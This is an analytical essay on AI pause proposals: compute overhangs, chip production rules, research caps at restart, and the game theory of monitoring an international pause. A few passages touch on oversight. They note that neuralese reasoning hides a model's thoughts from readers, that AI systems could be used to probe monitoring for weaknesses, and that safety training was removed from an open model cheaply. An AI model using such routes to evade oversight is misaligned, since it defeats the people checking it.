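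Companies could use extra chips almost at once to run more copies of existing models or let each copy work longer on a problem. The first gains in capability might therefore come within weeks, while gains from larger training runs might take several months.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. AI Impacts expects a lab that stops increasing the size of its training runs and later resumes to catch up only partly. One reason is that labs learn from each training run. A very large run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and some improvements in algorithms become useful only at larger scales.

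This learning would probably not slow a company much after a short pause. If factories kept expanding for two years, the world's stock of chips would grow to 6.3 times its old size, less than one tenfold step beyond what developers had used before. Forethought discusses a 10,000-fold increase after a much longer pause, which is four tenfold steps. If each step took a year of learning, a company could not make full use of the stock for about four years. AI researchers might shorten that time considerably, but nobody has tested how much.

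*Against “argument from overhang risk”* also argues that a company probably couldn't use up an overhang fast enough to take much time away from safety researchers, because so many steps have to happen in order. If the final stage of AI development would have taken a couple of years without a pause, the company would have to use up the overhang in months for the researchers to lose much time. Gan's model accounts for these sequential steps only indirectly, by assuming that the pace of research rises more slowly than compute.

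### Teams that have dispersed

AI research also depends on people who work well together. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* lists a concentration of very capable people working on the same problem among the inputs that a pause would weaken. Heninger expects investors to return quickly after a ban but thinks companies would need longer to win back researchers who had moved to other fields. A commenter on the essay doubts that a pause would keep people out of AI unless it lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to go on longer.

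The kind of pause probably matters more than its exact length. Under a ban on large training runs, companies could still serve customers and run small experiments, so most teams could stay together. In a near-total shutdown, AI companies would have little revenue and would struggle to pay their researchers for two years.

xAI and Meta show how much a good team matters when compute is plentiful. xAI's two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, although it used much of it for advertising and recommendations. Yet in May 2026 Newman counted both companies among those that had spent billions without matching OpenAI and Anthropic. He describes turnover among Meta's leaders and the departure of important staff from xAI, which could not make use of Colossus 1 itself.

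The experiences of these two companies are among the few pieces of direct evidence about capability. They suggest that a company can get much more compute and still produce disappointing models if its organization is weak. A leading lab would be in a better position after a pause, however, because it would still have its old models, code and records of past experiments.

A company might also need fewer people at restart than before. Newman thinks AI began to speed up its own development in 2026. Staff need salaries during a pause and may leave for other jobs, but a company can store a model and run thousands of copies as soon as the rules allow. If those copies could do most of the research, losing half the staff might slow the restart only a little, although fewer people would be left to check the models' work.

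## Proposals for chip production during a pause

Most plans for an AI pause regulate the use of existing chips but not the production of new ones. The few that cover production range from one that multiplies the world's compute by five each year to one that would permanently close the most advanced fabs. These proposals differ mainly on how likely a pause is to collapse and whether inspectors can track hardware more easily than research.

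### Building more compute under supervision

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario built around Plan A, the deal between the United States and China mentioned earlier. The group recommends the plan but does not predict it will happen. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work) from 2030 to 2040.

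Plan A slows software progress but not chip production. Compute grows about fivefold a year at first. From 2034 it grows by 26 to 100 percent a year, according to a supplement that Forethought quotes.

Plan A's figures imply that compute would grow roughly 10,000-fold by 2040, with a range of 2,500-fold to 40,000-fold depending on the slow phase. The recent rate of 2.5-fold a year would produce a similar total, about 9,500-fold in ten years. But after the first four years, Plan A's stock would be about 630 times its starting level, compared with 39 times at the recent rate. The early years would therefore need far more new fabs and power plants than the current trend does.

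Plan A calls for this much hardware partly because compute is harder to hide than algorithms. An algorithm can leak in a conversation and can't be taken back, whereas accelerators need fabs, large buildings and electricity, which inspectors can find and count. If AI improves mainly through larger training runs, a secret project that copies every known method still lacks the machines to use those methods well. Plan A also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which makes racing for new ones less profitable because competitors can copy them at once. Publishing them would be reckless if algorithms drove most of the progress, so the plan tries to make compute the main source of improvement.

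Extra compute would also let developers use safer methods that are less efficient. Many current models reason in written words, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of trouble. A model that reasons in its internal numbers, known as neuralese, may get more out of the same chips, but nobody can read its reasoning directly. Governments could ban neuralese and let companies make up the lost performance with more hardware. If compute had grown 100-fold, developers could choose a method that needed ten times as much computation and still have ten times as much effective compute as at the start.

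To deal with the overhang, Plan A would put data centers where the rival power could quickly destroy them if the deal failed.

Growth on this scale would also change who owns the compute. In Forethought's figures, the United States' share falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and the rest of the world holds the other 45 percent. This shift gives China a strong reason to sign, but Forethought considers it a serious drawback because China would be much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down.

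Forethought's main objection is that compute would keep accumulating during the deal, which would make the deal less stable and speed up a later takeoff. Each year, more companies and countries would own enough compute to develop superintelligence quickly on their own. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction without a deal at 99 percent has little to lose from faster development if the deal fails, but someone who puts it at 10 percent and expects a shortage of compute to keep the takeoff slow might conclude that Plan A would create most of the danger.

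Growth also makes inspection harder. A supplement to the plan estimates that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If the world's stock grew a hundredfold, the same share would equal half of the original stock. To keep secret projects below a fixed size, inspectors would have to account for a growing share of the chips.

In the discussion after the AI Futures Project released the scenario, a reader warned that if governments hold algorithms back while chips pile up, one easy discovery could have a much larger effect than in a world that had limited chips and let algorithms develop.

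### Holding hardware still while software improves

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, although it is not sure which is safer. Governments would first ban the construction of new compute and new fabs, and AI would improve slowly through better software. Developers would start with less capable models that are easy to check, and use those models to help make neuralese safe. Forethought thinks somebody has to solve that problem eventually, because otherwise the world would have to live indefinitely with the risk that someone adopts the banned methods.

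The implications for existing factories are less clear. If governments banned only new factories, existing ones would keep running, and the world's stock of chips would still reach 2.8 to 4.1 times its starting level in two years. To hold compute constant, governments would also have to limit existing factories to making replacement chips.

The argument for starting with software is that it keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors can detect violations quickly, whether governments can rule out secret projects, or whether anyone can make neuralese safe. The answers should become clearer over time. A government that started with software and then found neuralese too risky could allow more chips. If it started with hardware and then could not verify how people used the chips, it would have to persuade owners to destroy very valuable data centers and fabs.

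Switching to hardware growth would take a while, as Forethought admits, so the option to switch is more valuable if some factories stay in working order by making replacement chips or other chips.

A software-first approach also has an irreversible effect, because people cannot unlearn an algorithm. Suppose that algorithms improve at half the usual rate, so that a threefold gain takes two years instead of one, and that every improvement leaks. In five years, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold. A secret project that once needed 100,000 accelerators would then need about 6,400.

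Forethought suggests three partial remedies: better information security, a preference for algorithms that help only in very large training runs, and software tailored so closely to approved hardware that it runs badly on anything else. The second looks more promising than Barnett's results might suggest, because a method that takes little compute to discover may still help mainly at large scale. One commenter on *AI 2040* estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a small secret project would gain much less from leaks than the calculation above implies.

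A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, prefers a similar approach called "Plan A*". Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue, slowed by the shortage of chips. The staff member guesses that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

That guess seems to depend heavily on timing. In one model run from the same debate, compute for experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027. AI able to automate coding then arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, and the takeoff lasted more than five years instead of 1.3. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, automated coding arrived only about a year late and the takeoff lasted four years. The earlier stop therefore delayed the end of the takeoff by about 13 years, and the later one by less than four. A ban on growth lets companies keep the compute they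 already own, which by 2029 may be most of what they need.

### Tracking every new chip

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would let chip factories keep operating under inspection. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would also restrict research on new methods but let companies keep running existing models. The pause could last for decades.

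An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would carry out the inspections. The draft's rules for production and trade are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making AI chips at a factory with approved tracking | Allowed, unless the council sets a yearly limit |
| Making AI chips at a factory without it | Halted until the technical body approves the tracking |
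| Making phone, PC and other non-AI chips | Allowed |
| Selling AI chips to another member country | Normally approved, and tracked |
| Selling equipment for making AI chips to another member country | Requires the consent of the whole council |
| Selling AI chips or the equipment to make them to outsiders | Normally refused |
| Selling other advanced chips to outsiders | Requires authorization and tracking |

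Tracking runs from the fabrication of the logic dies and HBM, through packaging and assembly, to the accelerator's installation in a declared data center. "Advanced" chips are those made with a 28-nanometer or newer process.

Scher and colleagues recognize that AI chips can't be sharply distinguished from other chips, so the draft also counts total processing power. It requires any cluster of AI-capable chips with more processing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility. If a gaming card had a fifth of an H100's processing power, a cluster of more than 80 would exceed that threshold.

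The draft's treatment of converted factories looks like a weak point. It no longer requires monitoring once inspectors have supervised a factory's conversion to other products, but a converted logic line could secretly switch back within months. Another clause covers any factory that might be producing AI chips, and inspectors could perhaps use it to keep monitoring converted factories.

The yearly limit on chip production matters most for the overhang, but the draft leaves it optional. The limit would be meant to let customers replace aging chips and expand modestly while preventing a stockpile. The council can act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a limit. Without one, factories could make as many accelerators as they could sell, and customers running existing models would probably want a lot of them.

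A strict limit would leave the factories very little to produce at first. Most of the stock is new, so if chips are replaced after four years, about 7.5 percent of it would need replacing in each of the first two years. The starting stock equals 1.08 years of output, so replacements would use about 8 percent of the factories' former output. Letting the stock grow by 10 percent a year would raise that to 19 percent, leaving more than four fifths of the capacity to idle or convert.

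In the third and fourth years of a pause, chips from the last boom years before it would turn four years old. Replacing them on time would take about 45 percent of pre-pause output. Owners could delay some replacements because chips can keep working after four years, but a long pause that permits AI services would still need a substantial chip industry. Expanding by even 10 percent a year, the stock would grow 6.7-fold in 20 years, slightly more than it would in two years of production at the recent rate of growth.

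*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how a quota system could work. Governments would divide a worldwide production total among chip-producing countries and license their manufacturers, who would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. Inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. One model for this system is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use.

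That model would not limit chip production much, because legitimate demand for accelerators is enormous while running existing models is legal and customers can't get enough compute. To prevent an overhang, the quota would have to depend on the size of the existing stock, which Al Ramiah and colleagues list among the possible reasons to adjust a quota. It should also be set in processing power rather than number of chips.

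Any production rule has to work in Taiwan, which is not a party to many international agreements. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

**Breakout.** The most serious weakness of tracking is that the chips still exist and a government could decide to use them. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. A million H100s at the same efficiency would take about 17 minutes, and a training run a thousand times larger would take 12 days. Expelling inspectors would alert other countries but leave them little time to respond. Locks such as Buterin's could slow a government that did not know how to remove them.

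Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough. They also consider a complete ban on new AI chips, in case governments cannot track production or prevent smuggling. A ban would reduce the risk of diversion, but inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they were not making AI chips.

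The draft's ban on research addresses the algorithmic progress that could weaken Forethought's proposal. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's, and eventually home computers. Sudden advances are worse because they come with little warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

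### Stopping production altogether

The idea of simply halting chip production is old. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, asks whether cutting production by 95 percent for a few years would delay advanced AI. In its scenario, the leaders of chip companies agree to the cut voluntarily. A reader replied that Nvidia would have to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that broke the agreement would profit massively. The companies most likely to break it might also care least about safety.

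A law against producing AI chips would leave most companies no choice but to stop, since nearly all of them depend on TSMC, but countries would still have an incentive to continue. If everyone else stopped, Huawei would be the only large producer left, and buyers would pay it far more for each chip.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, supported a halt in principle. He wrote that a long, global and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if it included a moratorium on making some types of computing hardware. He also thought that such a pause would have major downsides and that governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger.

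He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West while chip production continued. AI development might move to countries with looser rules, and progress after the pause could be faster because developers would have more hardware. He therefore saw the overhang as a reason to include chip factories in any pause. His practical recommendation was milder. He wanted AI companies to state in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop, and governments to turn those commitments into law.

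In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), Itay Knaan Harpaz, a software executive, argues for immediately stopping the production and sale of new accelerators for training clusters. His argument starts with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trail the best closed models by three to 15 months, depending on the measure. Researchers removed the safety training from one of them, Llama 3 70B, in less than an hour for under $2.50. He argues that safety work at the leading companies therefore protects the public only until an open model catches up, and that only a limit on chips can prevent that.

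He regards fabs as the best place to set the limit, since an advanced one costs more than $20 billion and nobody could hide it. He thinks data centers are easier to hide. MIRI's draft is more optimistic about finding large ones. It suggests that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but leaves open whether they could find sites a tenth of that size.

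His proposal covers only training chips. That limit would be hard to enforce because the same accelerator can also do inference, so an effective halt would probably have to cover chips for both uses.

Knaan Harpaz wants a halt soon because he thinks its economic cost is growing. He cites estimates that AI investment accounted for 20 to 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025, and he expects a halt to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. TSMC's rising fixed costs support his point that delay makes a halt more expensive. A commenter was less certain because public concern about wages is also growing, which could make a halt politically easier.

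He answers the overhang objection by saying that governments could lift the moratorium gradually. This is fairly convincing for a halt that covers only production, because existing chips would stay in use throughout and no large stock would become available when it ended. New accelerators would begin to arrive months later, as fast as the restarted factories could make them. The answer is less convincing if governments also switch off existing chips, as in a near-total shutdown.

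More seriously, the existing chips may be enough to build dangerous AI, as Knaan Harpaz admits. He replies that halting production would at least keep training runs from growing. But OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government that gathered all the world's AI compute could have run a project seven to ten times as large as OpenAI's without new chips. After three years of ordinary software progress, a developer could also match an earlier model with about a 27th of the computation, so open models would keep catching up to the abilities of past models.

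China might refuse to join a freeze. Knaan Harpaz thinks it has good reasons to agree, since it is behind in chips and a freeze would keep the gap from widening. But a freeze would also keep China behind, with about a tenth of the United States' compute by Forethought's figures. Harpaz thinks a freeze is worth attempting despite the risk, but concedes that if the United States halted alone, it could lose its lead without making anyone safer.

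### Dismantling the supply chain

The AI researcher David Krueger went further in April 2026 and called for governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He fears that if the hardware remains and dangerous AI becomes steadily cheaper to build, governments will turn to mass surveillance, or start bombing data centers after a disaster. The supply chain would be relatively easy to shut down because it runs through a few companies in the United States and allied countries, and governments could compensate the owners. He thinks governments would also need to watch people with specialized chipmaking skills, in case some secretly started making chips again.

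Krueger expects consumers to lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. That may be true of the devices people already own, but the same fabs make processors for new ones. Closing only the HBM stacking and CoWoS lines would avoid most of the harm to consumers and be easier to reverse than closing the fabs.

Dismantling leaves no large stock of chips for a restart. MIRI estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to notice and intervene. Any proposal that keeps the chips would give less warning.

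Dismantling would make hidden chips much more important, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, thinks dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about a secret project with around 100,000 accelerators. If the world had 38 million H100-equivalents, as estimated for the start of 2027, such a project would hold about 0.3 percent of them. If governments had destroyed 99 percent of the declared chips, it would have more than a quarter as many as everyone else combined. It could also improve its algorithms for years while negotiations over a restart continued.

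Researchers might also find a method that needs little hardware. One critic of Plan A thinks this is likely if researchers remain free to publish, and would restrict the research itself. The objection applies to every proposal based on chips, although if there were fewer chips, there would be less hardware on which to use the method.

### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that the pause lasts two years and that factories finish their work in progress in cases where production stops. A stock of 1 equals the world's compute at the start of the pause.

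| Proposal | Stock after two years | Main cost | What inspectors must watch | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 25 | Very fast construction of fabs, data centers and power plants | How people use a rapidly growing stock | Low, since owners would have to give up working hardware |
| Software first, no new chips | 1.4 | Lost chip sales | Factories and leaks of algorithms | Medium for hardware, none for leaked algorithms |
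| MIRI draft without a limit | Up to 6.3 | Inspections, and lost sales if demand for existing models weakens | Every stage of production, and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | High for the rules, low for the chips already made |
| MIRI draft, 10 percent yearly expansion | 1.2 | More than four fifths of accelerator output | The same, plus the yearly total | High, if idle lines stay intact |
| Production moratorium | 1.4 | Lost chip sales | Factories | Six months to a year before new deliveries |
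| Dismantling | Far below 1 | The chips, the fabs and many other products | Hidden chips and attempts to rebuild | A decade or more |

The limited MIRI option would cost Nvidia and its suppliers roughly four fifths as much as the full halt estimated earlier. It would leave a slightly smaller stock of chips than a moratorium because its yearly limit includes chips already in production.

For a pause of one or two years, the two extremes, Plan A and dismantling, look hard to justify. Much of Plan A's extra compute would arrive before data centers had enough power to run it, so it could support few safer methods in that time. Dismantling would take far longer to undo than the pause was meant to last. Limiting new chips while keeping idle production lines in working order leaves a small overhang and lets governments reverse the decision within a year.

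A ten-year pause is a harder case. Idle factories would lose most of their staff and suppliers, and if a software-first approach leaked, the computation needed for a given capability could fall more than 200-fold, even at half the usual rate of progress. Plan A's argument for relying on hardware is strongest for a pause this long, but so is the objection to its 10,000-fold growth. There is good reason to prefer Plan A if one expects a long deal to hold, and to keep the chip stock small if one doubts it.

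Governments could begin tracking new chips before settling that question. A production quota, a halt and Plan A all depend on knowing how many accelerators exist and who has them. Dismantling chips would also require an accurate count, since a secret project might own any that were missing from it.

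## Planned restart and breakdown of a pause

In a planned restart, the pause ends on schedule while governments still control how companies use their compute. Governments can then keep a large stock of chips from speeding up AI development by limiting how many of them go to research. If the pause breaks down, everyone is free to use every chip at once, limited only by electricity, money and whatever safeguards the two sides set up in advance.

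### Following the old path a year late

Gan shows how a planned restart could cancel the effect of the extra chips. In his 12-month example, a company normally spends half of its compute on capability research, and its total compute quadruples during the pause. If the company limits research to an eighth of the new total, which equals half of the old total, it restarts with the same research compute it had when it stopped. Its compute then grows at the usual rate, so it progresses at its original speed and reaches every level of capability 12 months later than it would have without the pause.

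If compute grows at rate G and the pause lasts τ months, the research share has to fall from its usual value x₀ to

x₀ × e^(−Gτ).

The longer the pause, the lower the cap. In this scenario it is 12.5 percent after one year and about 3 percent after two.

The cap preserves 6.8 months of delay that the company would otherwise win back by catching up.

Companies might accept such a cap because it leaves them more compute to sell. If safety research stays at its usual 5 percent, customers get 82.5 percent of the compute instead of 45 percent.

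A fixed cap works only if compute grows after the restart as it would have without a pause. Otherwise, regulators would have to keep adjusting the cap. They could set it by multiplying the usual research share by the compute the company would have had at the same stage of its old growth path, then dividing by the compute it has now.

The table applies this rule to a two-year pause. It assumes that the company's compute follows the world's stock of chips, that the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that factory output returns to its usual growth at the restart.

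| Chip production during the pause | Research cap at the restart | Research cap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 8% | 8% |
| Computing power of output frozen | 18% | 29% |
| Work in progress only, deliveries resume at once | 36% | 43% |

If the factories stopped and needed eight months to resume deliveries, the cap would reach the usual 50 percent after about four months. Governments could then drop the cap, because the chip shortage alone would slow the company.

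Better algorithms would require a lower cap. Suppose chip output keeps growing for two years and software progress, at half its usual rate, makes each chip three times as effective. The cap would have to fall from 8 percent to a little under 3 percent.

The spare compute could also go to safety research. In one of Gan's policies, the company does only safety research for the first year. It then gives an eighth of its compute to capability research and the rest to safety until the takeoff period ends. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as he assumes, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers get no compute for 30 months. A milder version, with 7.5 months of preparation, gives customers 39 percent of the compute after the restart. It also leaves a risk of 8 percent, but only if safety research is as productive as he assumes.

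These percentages are based on judgment. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The cap's arithmetic does not depend on any of these figures.

### What inspectors would have to observe

To enforce a research cap, inspectors would need to know how much compute each company has and how the company divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. The total is easier to determine, since large data centers are hard to hide. Gan also considers it feasible to tell training from inference, but he expects more trouble separating safety research from capability research, since both involve training models and running experiments on them.

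Inference creates a similar problem. The AI systems that do a company's research run on the same kind of chips as those that serve its customers, and the company could describe the research systems as customers. Inspectors would have to know who was using the models and for what.

Small errors in enforcement matter more as the cap falls. Suppose a company passes off 5 percent of its compute as safety research and uses it to improve its models. Under a cap of 12.5 percent, its research compute rises by 40 percent and its pace of progress by about 18 percent, if pace grows with the square root of compute. Under a cap of 3 percent, the same deception raises its pace by more than 60 percent. The cap can in principle cancel the effect of a stockpile of any size, but a larger stockpile requires a lower cap, which makes a planned restart harder to police.

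Governments could avoid much of this by releasing the chips in stages. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips that were running, and would not have to classify those still switched off. But customers and safety researchers would also have to wait. Buterin's all-or-nothing lock could not support a staged release.

A rule limiting each company's monthly risk of catastrophe would be even harder to enforce than a cap on research compute, because assessors would have to estimate the risk itself, whereas compute is physical. The cap should take account of total compute, because a company limited to using a fixed percentage of its compute for research could buy more chips to regain its speed.

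### Is fast catch-up more dangerous?

Part of the risk from AI development depends on how long people live with a dangerous system, even though faster development seems more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risk from step risk, a distinction it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain vulnerable. Step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and does not grow with the time before that event.

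Gan applies both ideas to every level of capability. Operating a model of capability F carries a state risk of h(F) a month, because a model in use has more chances to cause a disaster the longer people use it. Advancing to a stronger model carries a step risk of k(F) per unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. If safety research achieves nothing, the total over the takeoff period is

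H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Faster progress makes the first integral smaller, since the company spends less time at each level. It leaves the second unchanged, because the company takes the same steps at any speed.

During a pause in this model, state risk continues, but the company then has more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent, even though safety research contributes nothing.

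A later pause is less effective because the company has to wait with a more dangerous model. At month 12.8, the state risk per month is more than nine times its starting level, and the risk added during the wait equals the risk removed afterwards. A pause that starts later than that raises total risk.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that each step is equally safe at any speed, so doubling a company's speed only doubles its step risk per month. In practice, a hurried company may test each model less carefully or move on to the next model before it understands the last one.

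If the risk of each step rose in proportion to speed, the faster catch-up after the 12-month pause would add about 0.29 to step risk, more than the pause reduced state risk. The probability of catastrophe would then rise by about 2.7 percentage points instead of falling by 4.7. If the risk of each step rose with roughly the 0.65 power of speed, the pause would not change the probability of catastrophe. Nobody knows the true relationship between speed and step risk, so the model cannot determine whether fast catch-up is safer.

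Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a broader argument for speed. If risky technologies already exist, stagnation is not safe. Faster development can bring protective technologies sooner and make a society richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they also say that faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, although it may raise the risk per period in the short run.

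Their argument applies only partly to a restart. The 2024 version is about all technologies accelerating together, including protective ones. A stockpile of AI chips would mainly speed up AI, and defenses that depend on construction, medical trials or new laws might not keep up. A government that had just lost control of a pause would also be in a poor position to spend its wealth wisely on safety. Gan cites the same authors' warning that catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

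Catching up more slowly has a clearer advantage once safety research works, because researchers learn more before each new model arrives. Gan simulates a 12-month pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety. If the company then follows its old path, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If it returns to its usual research share and catches up, the risk is 20 percent. The two pauses start six weeks apart, so the comparison is not exact. Most of the reduction from 75 percent comes from the safety research done during the pause, and a controlled restart seems to lower the risk by a few more points.

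Researchers may learn more from a pause late in development than from an earlier one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to move fastest just after an advanced system becomes available, when people can test the system itself. He imagines very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast ones for about another year, and then diminishing returns. His analysis, which considers only the interests of people alive today, also counts the harm of waiting, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

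Bostrom's late pause is compatible with Gan's warning against late pauses, because the warning applies when safety research achieves nothing. In another version of Gan's model, stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive, and half of early safety knowledge becomes useless by the end. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from month 0 to month 9.2, but the risk falls only slightly further, to 27 percent instead of 30.

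A short, late pause would leave less time for chips to accumulate, but it would have to stop people from deploying and improving the system while letting safety research on it continue. A near-total shutdown could take away the compute researchers need for their tests. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and according to Gan, he lists a compute overhang among the possible reasons.

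### Why an agreement may get weaker with time

A research cap needs a government that can enforce it, and an international pause needs at least two such governments. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have to last about ten years. One of the plan's supplements gives about a 50 percent chance that such a slowdown breaks down or weakens badly within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance for a two-year pause would be 13 percent. One of the plan's designers gives a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the deal's participants or comes close enough to force them to respond.

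A breakdown could start a race among many competitors. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's concern that a moratorium could let compute accumulate, or leave many developers just below the forbidden level and ready to race when it ends.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how growing compute can itself weaken an agreement. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause. The follower can advance through its own research or by learning from the leader, which at first accounts for about 81 percent of its progress. If only the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months.

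When both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute for its secret research. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

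To find out when the agreement stops being worthwhile, he gives each possible outcome a value for each country:

- 3.2 for advancing secretly without a response from the other country
- 2.5 for a pause that both countries respect
- 1.0 for a race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances

Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response has to come within w months, a cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). A cheater who escapes gains 2.2 compared with a race, while one who respects the pause gains 1.5. Monitoring therefore deters cheating only if

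e^(−mw) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Shorter response times need more monitoring.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month, which is enough only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9.

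| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 each country expects from a race, so neither would agree to pay for the monitoring.

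The date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. A response that takes two months to carry out moves the date to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5, because respecting the pause becomes more valuable. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for the countries to reach an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

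In this model, deterring cheating also falls well short of ensuring safety. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unattractive on average catches only 32 percent of cheaters in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

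The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

**Effect of chip production.** In Gan's model, chip factories most directly influence the growth of compute. Refitting his equations to the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, while keeping the initial catch-up time at 12 months, moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 27. If factories finished only their work in progress, the world's stock of compute would grow 1.4-fold, as much as it does in three months in his scenario. The catch-up time would fall slightly and then level off. A halt in chip production could therefore help an agreement last,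 besides limiting the damage if it failed.

### Putting data centers within the rival's reach

Plan A lets chips accumulate and relies on destroying most of them if the deal fails. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the sites. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as making progress reversible. Forethought calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

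A country cannot easily defend a data center beside its rival's territory, so the plan's designers expect the owner to destroy the equipment as it leaves to keep the rival from seizing it. They hope this would prevent a battle over the sites, which would be more likely if the data centers were farther from the rival.

Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in storage, safe from destruction. Forethought reports that the reserves would match each country's share of compute before the deal. After a breakdown, the world would return to roughly that amount of hardware and that balance of power. The designers also suggest adding chips, similar to the Taalas design described earlier, that can run only one approved, safer model. These chips could keep services running without supporting a race.

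The reserves would not fully restore the earlier state of AI development, because algorithms published during the deal would make the same chips far more effective.

**Detecting a violation in time.** Forethought's first objection is that inspectors might need days to detect cheating, and by then the cheater could have finished its new models or copied them elsewhere. A cheater with millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could also use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests building safeguards into AI systems worldwide so that they refuse such work, although people strengthening the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

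More compute makes monitoring harder. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that a takeoff in 2033 would be 25 times faster. If that also cut the response time in Gan's model to one twenty-fifth, inspectors would need 25 times as much monitoring.

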